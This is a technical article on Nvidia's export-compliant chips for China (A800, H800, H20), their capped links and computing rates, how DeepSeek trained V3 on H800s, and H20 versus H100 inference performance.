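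Developers can also reduce the data sent between cards during training. They can give each card a set of consecutive, complete layers, so that data moves between cards only when it passes from one set to the next. Or they can give each group of cards its own copy of the model and its own training examples, so that the groups exchange only their corrections to the model after each round. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across cards in training because the H800's links made this inefficient.

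The cap does not directly affect traffic between servers. NVLink connects the processors inside one server, while traffic to other servers goes through network cards, and Shen and colleagues list the same typical network speed for H800 and H100 servers. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, is quoted in Lee (2022), *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, calling the A800's slower links a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. The slower links are a downgrade, but the downgrade applies within each server, regardless of how many chips the data centre has.

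### How much slower in practice

Direct tests of an H800 against an H100 on the same job are hard to find. In spring 2023, industry experts told Reuters that the H800 would probably take 10% to 30% longer than an H100 on some AI tasks and could double some costs. This is the estimate usually cited, but it was a forecast made before Nvidia had begun to ship the chip in large numbers.

A measurement from Ant Group makes the range plausible. Shen and colleagues ran a model of 32 billion parameters on eight H800s and gave it a very long input, of about 64,000 word fragments. Communication took 36% of the time needed to read it. This share can be used to estimate the H800's slowdown against the H100, whose links are 2.25 times as fast. If communication sped up by the same factor, it would take 16% of the original time instead of 36%, and the whole job would take 80%. The H800 would therefore take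 25% longer than an H100. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because part of the communication time consists of fixed delays that faster links do not shorten.

Even the uncapped H100 has slow links relative to its computing rate. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) compared training on clusters of A100s and H100s, using the best way of splitting the work for each. The A100s achieved about 60% of their peak computing rate and the H100s only 41%, because the computing rate had more than tripled while NVLink speed had risen just 50%. For every thousand 16-bit operations, the A100's links can move 1.9 bytes, the A800's 1.3, the H100's 0.9 and the H800's only 0.4. The H800's links were therefore more severely capped than the A800's, relative both to the original chip and to the computing rate.

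Chinese buyers still had good reason to want the H800. Tencent estimated in April 2023 that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days to four. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, told Reuters that the AI companies he talked to saw the chip's handicap as "relatively small and manageable".

The gap in link speed would have grown under the same rule, because the ceiling was fixed while the uncapped products improved. Nvidia pointed out at the time that the controls required "an expanding gap between the two markets". The B200, the successor to the Hopper chips, has 1,800 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, and a version for China would have had to give up more than two-thirds of that.

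### "Cannot be programmed to exceed it"

Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, wording that echoes the 2022 rule. Lee reported that Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip and that the department declined to comment, so the only public support for the claim is Nvidia's word.

AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports Nvidia's statement as saying that the A800's hardware ensures compliance. But the word "hardware" is the outlet's own, not part of the quotation, so the article doesn't show that Nvidia confirmed the limit is in hardware. Nvidia was even vaguer about the H800, telling Reuters only that "our 800-series products are fully compliant with export control regulations".

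The statement would be true of several different designs. Nvidia might have burnt fuses that cut off the surplus links. It might have left the links intact and used signed firmware to keep them off, in which case Nvidia could turn them on but customers could not. Or the server board might have no wiring for them. HotHardware supposed, without offering evidence, that the A800 had a lock like "LHR", the limiter Nvidia put on gaming cards to slow cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia's guide to Fabric Manager shows that the number of links differs but gives no reason.

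An inactive link may still be functional. The H100 NVL, a plug-in version of the H100, has 18 links on its chip and uses 12 of them. Dell's *NVLInk Inactive and DCGMI Failure on NVIDIA H100NVL with Bridge* explains that the other six are on standby in case a working link fails. At least on that product, then, the spare links work, and something other than a fuse keeps them idle. Hopper cards also have the stored NVLink setting described earlier, which Nvidia could have used to cap the H800 reversibly. Whether it did has not been made public. None of this applies to the A800, which belongs to the previous generation.

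On the plug-in A800, the limit on link speed is probably on the card itself rather than in the bridge, the small separate part that a buyer attaches to connect two cards. Lenovo Press lists a bridge for the A800 that also fits other Nvidia cards of the same series. In a server, re-enabling the disabled links on the chip might not be enough, because the board would also need wiring from each of them to a switch, and the switches would have to accept the additional connections.

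### The search for restored links

A Chinese-language search for A800s with their full links restored found no documented case. The results concern ordinary faults. In one typical thread on Nvidia's Chinese developer forum, *centOS8 2×A800环境下无法启动fabric manager*, the owner of a machine with two A800s cannot get Fabric Manager to start, and the log from July 2024 shows many NVLink connections that the software failed to detect. The owner was only trying to get the permitted links to work. One search in one language is weak evidence and could easily miss something that a few companies had done privately.

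The evidence on whether the H800's links can be restored to full speed is indirect. Engineers at Ant Group, who had good reason to want faster links, treated the NVLink limit of 400 gigabytes per second as a fixed property of the chip and looked for capacity elsewhere in the server. Their software, FlexLink, leaves NVLink's speed unchanged and sends part of the traffic between processors through the PCIe connections and network cards, which otherwise sit idle while NVLink is busy.

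The combined paths were up to 27% faster than NVLink alone when cards only had to collect data from one another. Summing partial results was up to 26% faster between two cards but only 2% faster across all eight, because the longer delays on the side routes added up over the 14 steps of the ring. A model with split layers depends most on this eight-card summing.

Switching the H800's ten missing links back on would have raised its NVLink speed by 125%. Ant Group's engineers instead wrote about 4,000 lines of code for a gain of at most 27%, which suggests that in 2025 they knew of no way to restore the links.

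## How DeepSeek trained on H800s despite the slower links

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained on 2,048 H800s. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. DeepSeek designed both the model and its training software around the chip's slow links, whereas Ant Group's engineers had looked for idle connections inside the server. DeepSeek's engineers published most of the details, making this the best-documented workaround for any capped chip.

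### The run in numbers

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and put the cost at $5.576 million. Because that figure is based on a rental price, it does not show what the company paid for its cluster. It also covers only the final run, not the research or earlier trial runs. For 8-bit arithmetic alone, Zhao and colleagues ran trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3.

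The published figures are consistent with one another. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per day, so the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text would have taken 54 days and 2.67 million GPU hours. That leaves about 120,000 hours of the published total for the later stages of training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an outside analysis from November 2026, estimated that training a model of this size on this much text takes 2,000 to 2,500 chips two to three months.

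### A few experts per token

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256 smaller networks called experts. For each token, the layer scores these experts and uses only eight of them, plus one more that every token shares. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while an ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters.

This greatly reduces the computing needed for training. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

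Training a mixture-of-experts model like V3 takes a lot of memory and a lot of communication between cards. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s, and training needs far more than that. The experts therefore have to be spread over several servers. In the arrangement DeepSeek's engineers describe, each of 64 cards in eight servers holds four experts from every layer of experts. At each of these layers, every token has to be sent to the cards that hold the experts it needs, and the results sent back.

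A mixture of experts reduces the computing needed, which the H800 could do at full speed, but adds communication between chips, which its links slowed. However, placing whole experts on different cards let DeepSeek avoid splitting individual layers, which the slow links would have hampered most. Much of the added traffic also ran between servers, where the cap did not apply.

### No more than four servers

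Each GPU in DeepSeek's cluster had its own network card, with a usable speed of about 40 gigabytes per second. NVLink, which connected the GPUs within a server, reached about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction. Sending a token to another server therefore took about four times as long as sending it to another GPU in the same server.

If a token's eight experts sat in eight different servers, its card would have to send eight copies over the network. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The card sends one copy to each server, and a card there forwards it over NVLink to the neighbouring cards that hold the experts. This eases the shortage of bandwidth between servers by moving some of the traffic onto NVLink, even though NVLink is the capped connection.

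A rough calculation shows that the H800's capped NVLink connections were fast enough to forward tokens to experts. If sending one copy of a token through the network card takes one unit of time, sending four copies takes four units. Forwarding the token to eight experts requires at most eight copies over NVLink, each taking a quarter of a unit, for a total of two units. Both kinds of transfer can run at once, so NVLink is idle about half the time. On an H100, whose links are 2.25 times as fast, the forwarding would take 0.9 units, but the whole exchange would still take four.

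Because of the limit, the model cannot always use the eight experts it scores highest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on V3's successor, reports that the company redesigned how the cards divide the work and removed the limit, so the new model can send a token to any number of servers.

### Twenty of 132 SMs

The H800's SMs had to handle this data movement as well as the model's arithmetic. They collected tokens from the network, passed them to the correct neighbouring GPU, added up the results returned by several experts and converted numbers from one format to another. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each GPU's SMs to communication, which left fewer for arithmetic.

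DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), or about 15%, for communication between GPUs. Calculations whose speed depends only on the number of SMs take about 18% longer with the remaining 112 than with all 132. The overall slowdown was probably smaller, because not every step of training keeps all the SMs busy.

The export cap does not explain the whole 15%, because the SMs were mostly joining the network inside each server to the one between servers, and an H100 cluster has the same two networks. The number of SMs needed for communication also turned out to depend largely on programming. According to the release notes for the second version of *DeepEP*, DeepSeek's published communication software, training like V3's now needs 4 to 6 SMs instead of 24, at equal or better speed. (The 24 is slightly above the figure in the 2025 paper.) Six SMs are less than 5%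 of the chip's total. Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2* dates that release to shortly before V4, which came out in April 2026. An H800 bought in 2023 could therefore regain most of those SMs for arithmetic, even though its links are no faster.

### Calculating while the data travels

To keep the cards busy during transfers, DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe.

Each card holds a set of consecutive layers. In training, each small batch of text passes forward through all the cards, and then the corrections to the model pass backward. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends of this sequence of cards, so a card can work on a forward step of one batch and a backward step of another. While one batch's tokens travel to the experts, the card does calculations for the other batch. The transfer takes as long as before but adds almost nothing to the total time, according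 to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

DualPipe eases the shortage of bandwidth both within and between servers, but it uses more memory because running the pipeline in two directions requires two copies of the model's parameters. The *Review* adds that later work found the second direction unnecessary, so DeepSeek could have avoided the extra memory use. DualPipe also left some idle time. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.9 seconds, in which cards were idle for 2.1 seconds because the pipeline was filling or emptying.

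V4 applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Its software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing each group as soon as its tokens arrive, while the next group's tokens are still in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, in tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made the finished model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as software that did not merge computation with data transfer.

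### 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek ran most of V3's large matrix multiplications on 8-bit numbers, where developers commonly used 16-bit ones. Besides doubling the peak rate and halving the memory needed, this reduced the data sent between cards. Tokens are sent to the experts at one byte per number instead of two, but the results return at two bytes because they need more precision. This cuts the round-trip total by a quarter, from four bytes per number to three.

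Training with 8-bit numbers is difficult because eight bits can represent very few different values. DeepSeek's engineers divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scaling factor, so that a few extreme values would not reduce the precision of the rest. In the trial runs, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. But Hopper's tensor cores do not apply such factors, so the chip has to keep moving partial results to its slower general-purpose units, which offsets some of the speedup. The tensor cores also round off more than the engineers wanted when adding up products.

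DeepSeek's engineers also devised an 8-bit format that stores the logarithms of numbers. It was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit formats and could have reduced the return traffic, but they left it out because encoding and decoding it on the chip would have added 50% to 100% to the communication work.

### How close this came to an H100

While training V3, each H800 performed 385 trillion useful operations per second, or 432 trillion on a more generous way of counting. The lower figure is 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak. (That percentage flatters the run, since the peak for the 8-bit part of the work is twice as high.)

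DeepSeek has not published the same training run on H100s. The closest comparison is *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes training a model of V3's design on 1,024 H100s with Nvidia's own software. Those chips had full-speed NVLink, which the software used to split some layers between pairs of cards. It also used 8-bit arithmetic and DeepSeek's communication library. Each H100 reached 368 trillion operations per second.

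This does not make the H800 the better chip, since the two teams may have counted operations differently, and DeepSeek had tuned its software to one model on one cluster, while Nvidia's has to serve many models and clusters. But if the slower links had slowed DeepSeek by, say, a third, this comparison should show a gap of about that size, and it does not.

### What DeepSeek asked hardware makers to change

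Zhao and colleagues end most parts of their 2025 paper with requests to chip designers. Most prominently, they want a separate processor for communication, so that the SMs only have to do arithmetic. They also want makers to merge the network inside the server with the one between servers, so that a token can reach any card without software to forward it. For 8-bit training, they ask for tensor cores that add more precisely and apply scaling factors themselves, and they note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already apply the scaling factors. They also request circuits that compress data as it enters the network, which would have made an idea like the logarithmic format practical.

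The engineers also discuss faster links, mainly for running finished models. They calculate that network cards running at 50 gigabytes per second would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. The theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 with a Blackwell system that connects 72 processors at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. The lower limit comes from the network cards, so it applies equally to H800 and H100 servers that use the same cards.

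A year later the company had moved away from asking for bandwidth as such. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when links are fast enough that the software can hide all communication behind calculation:

computing rate / link speed ≤ operations per token and expert / bytes sent per token and expert

For the larger V4 model, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. The paper advises makers not to devote chip area to bandwidth beyond that point.

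The rule gives a rough measure of what the H800 lost. Its links carry 200 gigabytes per second in one direction, enough to support 1,230 trillion operations per second. That is more than the chip's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion but well short of its 8-bit peak of about 2,000 trillion. The H100's 450 gigabytes per second would support 2,760 trillion, more than either peak. In practice, V3's training ran at around 400 trillion, so either chip would have had bandwidth to spare inside the server. A single network card, at 50 gigabytes per second, supports only about 310 trillion, so the bottleneck is again between the servers.

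V4's engineers also ran into a power limit. When software keeps the arithmetic units, memory and network busy at once, the chip draws so much electricity that it slows itself down, so the V4 paper recommends more power headroom.

### The chips DeepSeek used next

The 2023 rule had stopped sales of the H800, so DeepSeek could not simply buy more. In December 2025, after a report that the company was using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia said that "while smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive", as quoted in ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. Two months later, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew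 or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence about DeepSeek's training hardware in November 2026. Training starts from random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) the chip has. Traces of that pattern remain in the finished model, which anyone can download from DeepSeek. V3 matches the Hopper generation, but the method cannot tell an H800 from an H100. The smaller V4 model matches Blackwell chips with 148 SMs, and the larger one matches Blackwell chips with 152. For 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method's results agreed with the disclosure every time.

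This is strong evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to create the initial numbers. DeepSeek could have trained on a different kind of chip, but that would be odd. The evidence does not show where the chips were. Chips in a rented data centre in Malaysia would leave the same trace as smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia, and until November 2026 the law treated those two cases very differently.

V4's design would fit the finding, because there is much less reason to limit how many servers a token may visit when 72 processors share one fast network, as in the largest Blackwell systems. The paper, however, attributes the choice to a redesigned division of work.

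DeepSeek also wants to depend less on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the two companies are already designing later chips together.

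### Did software defeat the cap, or did the cap miss?

One interpretation of V3 is that the export cap failed because clever software made up for it. The United States slowed the links to hamper training, but DeepSeek still trained a leading model, at a speed per chip similar to that of H100s. Nvidia may have helped. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support. His letter quoted the company crediting "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the results on the H800 of R1, a reasoning model built on V3 (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026)).

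A competing interpretation is that the training run succeeded because Nvidia never cut the H800's computing speed. Training V3 took about 3.7 trillion trillion operations, which 2,048 H800s, each computing as fast as an H100, completed in under two months. On this view, the run shows that limiting the links between chips is a weak restriction when computing speed is not limited, and it provides little evidence about the effect of limiting computing speed.

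The rival reading is better supported. Software can reduce communication delays by overlapping communication with calculation, but this doesn't make up for a chip's lack of computing power. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's computing rate. Running at the same share of peak speed as the H800s, a cluster of 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year for V3's main training run. At twice that share, it would still have needed about six months. DeepSeek could have made up the difference by using about 13,700 H20s, but it would have had to pay for the extra hardware and electricity.

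Mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic also reduce the computation required. Both techniques would help developers with H20s, but they would help those with uncapped chips too, so the gap between the two groups would remain.

DeepSeek's software did not entirely make up for the H800's slower links between cards. Most of its methods dealt with the slow network between servers, a problem that H100 clusters share. The clearest concession to the cap was the decision not to split layers between cards. This was a real restriction, but it was manageable for a mixture-of-experts model and would have hindered a developer training a huge dense model more.

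DeepSeek's engineers could not use software to get around the limit on the number of chips. They had designed a network for up to 16,384 processors but deployed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

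## H20: a quarter of the matrix rate per core, full memory and links

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia reduced the link speed and kept the computing rate. The 2023 rule blocked that approach, so Nvidia reduced the computing rate for the H20 instead. The H20 uses the same Hopper design as the H100 and H800. It has full-speed NVLink and larger, faster memory than the H100, but only 15% of the H100's computing rate.

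| Server module | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| NVLink (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | about 19.4 | about 2.9 |

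The H20's specifications come from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The H100's computing rates and memory figures come from the University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its own cluster and marks which of Nvidia's advertised rates apply only to sparse matrices. On dense matrices at 16 bits, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Many comparisons mix sparse and dense rates. For example, *FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares the H20's 148 trillion operations per second with 1,979 trillion for the H100, a 13-fold gap, but the H100 figure is its sparse rate.

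The H20 has six 16-gigabyte stacks of memory, one more than the H100, according to Zhang, who analysed the chip for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology in November 2023. The H100's five stacks provide 3,350 gigabytes per second, or 670 each. Six stacks at that speed would provide 4,020, so the sixth stack explains the whole gain in bandwidth.

Nvidia set the H20's total processing performance (TPP) just below 2,400, where the lower tier of the 2023 rule starts. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 296 trillion at 8 bits, and multiplying either rate by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368. The threshold is 1.4% higher. The H20 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.91, against the rule's limit of 3.2 for a chip with this TPP. UNIKO's Hardware (2024), a Chinese-language technology site, published the same density of 2.9 before the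 chip went into mass production. The TPP limit was tighter than the density limit, which would have allowed a chip of this size a TPP of about 2,600.

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than half the rate of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. But its links are fast relative to its computing speed, and can move 6.1 bytes for every thousand operations, compared with 0.9 on the H100 and 0.4 on the H800. Zhang expected a large H20 cluster to perform roughly like a large A800 cluster, and thought it would be difficult to train models with 100 billion or more parameters on it.

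### Missing cores explain only part of the drop

Nvidia never published the H20's core count. Mujtaba took the figure of 78 SMs from an entry in the results database of Geekbench, a benchmark program. The server H100 has 132. If Nvidia had only switched off cores, the H20 would perform 989 × 78 / 132, or about 584 trillion 16-bit operations per second, four times its published rate.

So there must be a second limit, which slows the tensor cores in the SMs that still work. This is an inference from published figures, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The table tests it against the other specifications, with the H100's general-purpose rates from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*. All rates are in trillions of operations per second. (TF32 is an Nvidia format that trades some of the precision of 32-bit numbers for speed.)

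| Kind of arithmetic | H100 | Expected from 78 SMs | H20 as published | Published / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 1,169 | 296 | 0.25 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 584 | 148 | 0.25 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 292 | 74 | 0.25 |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 67 | 40 | 44 | 1.11 |
| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 34 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

All three tensor-core rates come out at a quarter. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic shows no extra cut at all.

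That contrast rules out a lower clock speed as the cause. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, puts the H100 at 4,096 16-bit tensor operations and 256 ordinary 32-bit operations per SM per clock tick. For 78 full-speed SMs to perform only 148 trillion tensor operations per second, the clock would have to drop to about 0.46 billion ticks per second. The general-purpose units would then perform 9 trillion operations per second instead of 44 trillion. The H20's 400-watt power limit can't be the cause either, because it works by lowering the clock.

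The H20's published rate of 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second is too high for 78 SMs running at the H100's top clock speed. They should perform 40 trillion, and reaching 44 trillion would take about 87 SMs. The H20 may run at a higher clock, the Geekbench entry may have come from a chip that differs from the final product, or Nvidia's figure may be too high. Under any of these explanations, the H20 still has a second limit, on the tensor rate per SM. With 87 SMs, the expected tensor rate would be 652 trillion operations per second, even further above the published one. For missing cores alone to explain the cut, the H20 would need to have about 20 SMs, which could perform only 10 trillion ordinary operations per second.

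Geekbench scores also suggest that the limit doesn't slow the whole SM. In a test that relies on the general-purpose units, the H20 scored 248,992, which is 29% below a 132-SM H100, even though the H20 has 41% fewer SMs. Its score would have been much lower if everything in the SM ran at a quarter of the speed.

The limit also appears in measured performance. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) reports tests on a working cluster of H20s at Taikang, a Chinese insurance group, where 8-bit matrix software reached 89% of the published peak. That is about 263 trillion operations per second, compared with the 1,169 trillion that 78 unrestricted SMs could perform.

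Nvidia had already cut the 64-bit rate drastically on the plug-in H800 without removing any cores, so Hopper evidently had a way to slow one kind of arithmetic without slowing the rest. It is unknown whether Nvidia used the same method on the H20's tensor cores.

### What sets the quarter rate?

No source found establishes where Nvidia enforces the tensor-core limit. Zhang made the most detailed attempt to work it out, starting from how quickly the chip appeared. The US government announced the new thresholds on October 17, 2023, and Nvidia had samples by November 9, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Three weeks is far too short to design and manufacture a new chip, so Zhang concluded that Nvidia had cut down Hopper chips that were meant for the H800 but had not yet been packaged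 with their memory.

Zhang supposed that the factory cut connections, perhaps with a laser, and that Nvidia changed the firmware to match. Such cuts would be irreversible. But Zhang called the question of the tensor cores inconclusive, and laser cutting is a poor explanation for their slowdown. Cutting a wire is a good way to disable a block, but slowing the tensor cores in every working SM by the same factor would take many matching cuts on each chip. A fuse or a firmware setting could slow them electrically instead.

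Each SM has four tensor cores, so Nvidia could have reached a quarter of the matrix rate by switching off three of them or by running all four at a quarter of their speed. The published rates fit both. Software written for the chip is weak evidence that all four are running slowly. Hopper's main matrix instruction works on blocks of at least 64 rows and divides each block among four groups of threads. Each group runs on a different quarter of the SM, which has its own tensor core. Dege and colleagues use this instruction on the H20. The instruction probably wouldn't work normally if three of the four tensor cores were disabled, though the hardware might be able to redirect the work.

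If the tensor cores are intact and firmware limits them, removing the limit would raise the H20 to about 584 trillion operations per second without re-enabling any disabled cores. Its TPP would be about 9,350, nearly twice the threshold of the upper tier. If a fuse limits the tensor cores directly, the owner cannot remove the limit. The H20 is also missing SMs, which a reader commenting on an article by Shilov in Tom's Hardware attributed to fuses. Nvidia usually disables cores this way, but the reader offered no evidence specific to the H20.

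Three searches in English and Chinese found no report of an H20 unlocked to have faster tensor cores or more SMs. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* reported the closest case in October 2026, the removal of a tensor-core rate limit on gaming cards. This did not extend to any Hopper chip.

The lack of reports of anyone quadrupling the H20's speed does not prove that nobody has, since a company that had done so would have good reason to keep quiet. Still, Chinese companies bought the chip in large numbers, and their engineers publish a lot about it. Liu treats the published computing rate as a fixed limit and tries to waste less of it, as does Dege's team, which includes an engineer at Tencent.

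### Is the H20 faster than the H100 at inference?

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running trained language models (inference), and their headline named the H20. In August 2025, 羅, summarising a MarketWatch report for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, still gave the H20 a 20% lead.

The earlier example, a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, can test this, because it fits on one card of either kind. For a single user, generating a token takes as long as fetching the model from memory:

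time per token = model size / memory bandwidth

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this relation to set an upper limit on speed. The H20 needs 70 / 4,000 seconds, or 17.5 milliseconds. The H100 needs 20.9. (The earlier figure of 23 came from rounding its bandwidth to 3 terabytes per second.)

Reading the prompt depends on computing instead:

time to read the prompt = 2 × parameters × tokens in the prompt / computing rate

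Processing a prompt of 8,000 tokens, about the length of a long report chapter, takes 1,120 trillion operations. At peak 8-bit rates, this would take 3.8 seconds on the H20 and 0.57 seconds on the H100.

| 70-billion-parameter model, one user | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one token | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 0.57 s | 3.8 s |
| Reading 8,000 tokens and writing 500 | 11.0 s | 12.5 s |
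| Reading 8,000 tokens and writing 2,000 | 42.4 s | 38.8 s |

The H20 generates text 19% faster than the H100, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure, but it starts every reply 3.2 seconds later and catches up only after about 950 tokens. The H100 would therefore be faster for a chatbot that summarises long documents in a paragraph, and the H20 would be faster for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. For a single user, the H20's lead never exceeds 19%.

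The comparison changes with many users at once, because the chip fetches the model once for all of them but does more arithmetic for each additional user. According to Liu, the H20 can do about 74 operations per byte fetched before computing becomes the bottleneck, and the H100 can do about 590. In this example each user adds two operations per byte, so the H20 reaches its limit at 37 users. Above about 44 users, the H100 generates text faster.

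On a single card, though, memory would run out before that, because it also has to hold a record of each conversation. For a typical model of this size, with the record in 8-bit form, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for 19 such conversations, and the H100 has 10, enough for seven. Filled to capacity, the H20 would generate about 800 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 300, a far bigger lead than the 20% that SemiAnalysis claimed.

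The H20's advantage shrinks again once prompts are counted. If every conversation begins with a new 8,000-token prompt and the card does one job at a time, the H20 spends so long processing prompts that the H100 completes more requests unless the answers exceed about 1,500 tokens. The example is also unusually favorable to the H20 because the model nearly fills an H100's memory. Splitting the model across two cards leaves the H20s with only 36% more memory for conversations than the H100s.

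SemiAnalysis's claim therefore holds up fairly well for generating text, and in some cases is too modest. It is wrong for inference in general, because inference also includes reading the prompt, which the H20 does 6.7 times more slowly.

A later version of the H20 has 141 gigabytes of memory, the same as the H200. If it also has the H200's bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, it would generate a token in 14.6 milliseconds, 43% faster than the H100. Its TPP would still be 2,368, because the formula doesn't include memory.

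### Results from working systems

Real chips fall short of these peaks by different amounts. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured text generation for a single user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower Nvidia card, used 81%. Liu attributes such shortfalls to a fixed delay each time the computer starts a new piece of work on the chip. When a small model takes only a few milliseconds to fetch, these delays cancel much of the benefit of faster memory. They matter less for a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes far longer to fetch.

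In the tests at Taikang, the H20s reached 81% of their rated bandwidth when copying data. At that speed, a token in the example would take 21.6 milliseconds instead of 17.5.

Liu calculated how fast 16 H20s in two servers could run a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, using the chip's published computing and memory speeds and the communication speeds measured on the cluster. With 64 users and 8,000 tokens of context each, memory traffic takes at least 19.7 milliseconds per token, arithmetic 3.0, and communication between cards 8.9. Arithmetic is a small part of the total even though the H20 has 15% of the H100's computing rate. In this arrangement the cards run out of memory at about 70 users, long before computing becomes the bottleneck.

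Dividing the work differently, to avoid storing the same conversation data on every card, raises the capacity to about 644 users. Scaling up Liu's figures suggests that the cap would then limit speed again, because at 644 users the arithmetic would take about 30 milliseconds per token and the memory traffic about 20.

For a single user, neither chip speed nor link speed matters much in this system. Liu puts the minimum time per token at 4.9 milliseconds, of which 4.0 are fixed delays in 122 exchanges between the cards. These delays were the same inside a server as between servers, so the H20's full-speed NVLink does not shorten them.

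The H20 is slower than the H100 at reading prompts. By Liu's calculation, 16 H20s working at half their peak rate need at least 256 milliseconds to read 8,000 tokens, and 16 H100s would need 38. Operators can respond by dividing the work among cards differently for reading prompts and generating text. Ant Group and LMSYS, a group that develops software for running language models, did this on 16 H20s. They split the model's attention calculations among the cards of one server to read prompts, and gave each card its own users across two servers to generate text.

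The H20's larger memory can also reduce the number of servers a buyer needs. In 8-bit form, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are too large for a server with eight H100s but fit in one with eight H20s, which have 768 gigabytes in total.

Dege and colleagues studied this setup, R1 on a single server of eight H20s, and found that it wasted much of its limited computing power on attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the whole conversation so far. R1 does this in 128 parallel parts called heads, or 16 per card. Hopper's matrix instruction takes at least 64 rows at a time, so the software added 48 rows of padding to the 16 real ones, which made three-quarters of the work useless. The H20, unlike the H100, has no computing power to spare for this.

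They transposed the calculation so that the conversation, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long, fills the rows, and the 16 heads go into the other dimension, where the instruction accepts smaller sizes. With 16 conversations of 64,000 tokens each, attention ran 2.78 times as fast as with DeepSeek's software. The gain for the whole model is much smaller. In a case with shorter conversations, attention took about 30% of the time, so the same speedup there would cut the total time by about a fifth.

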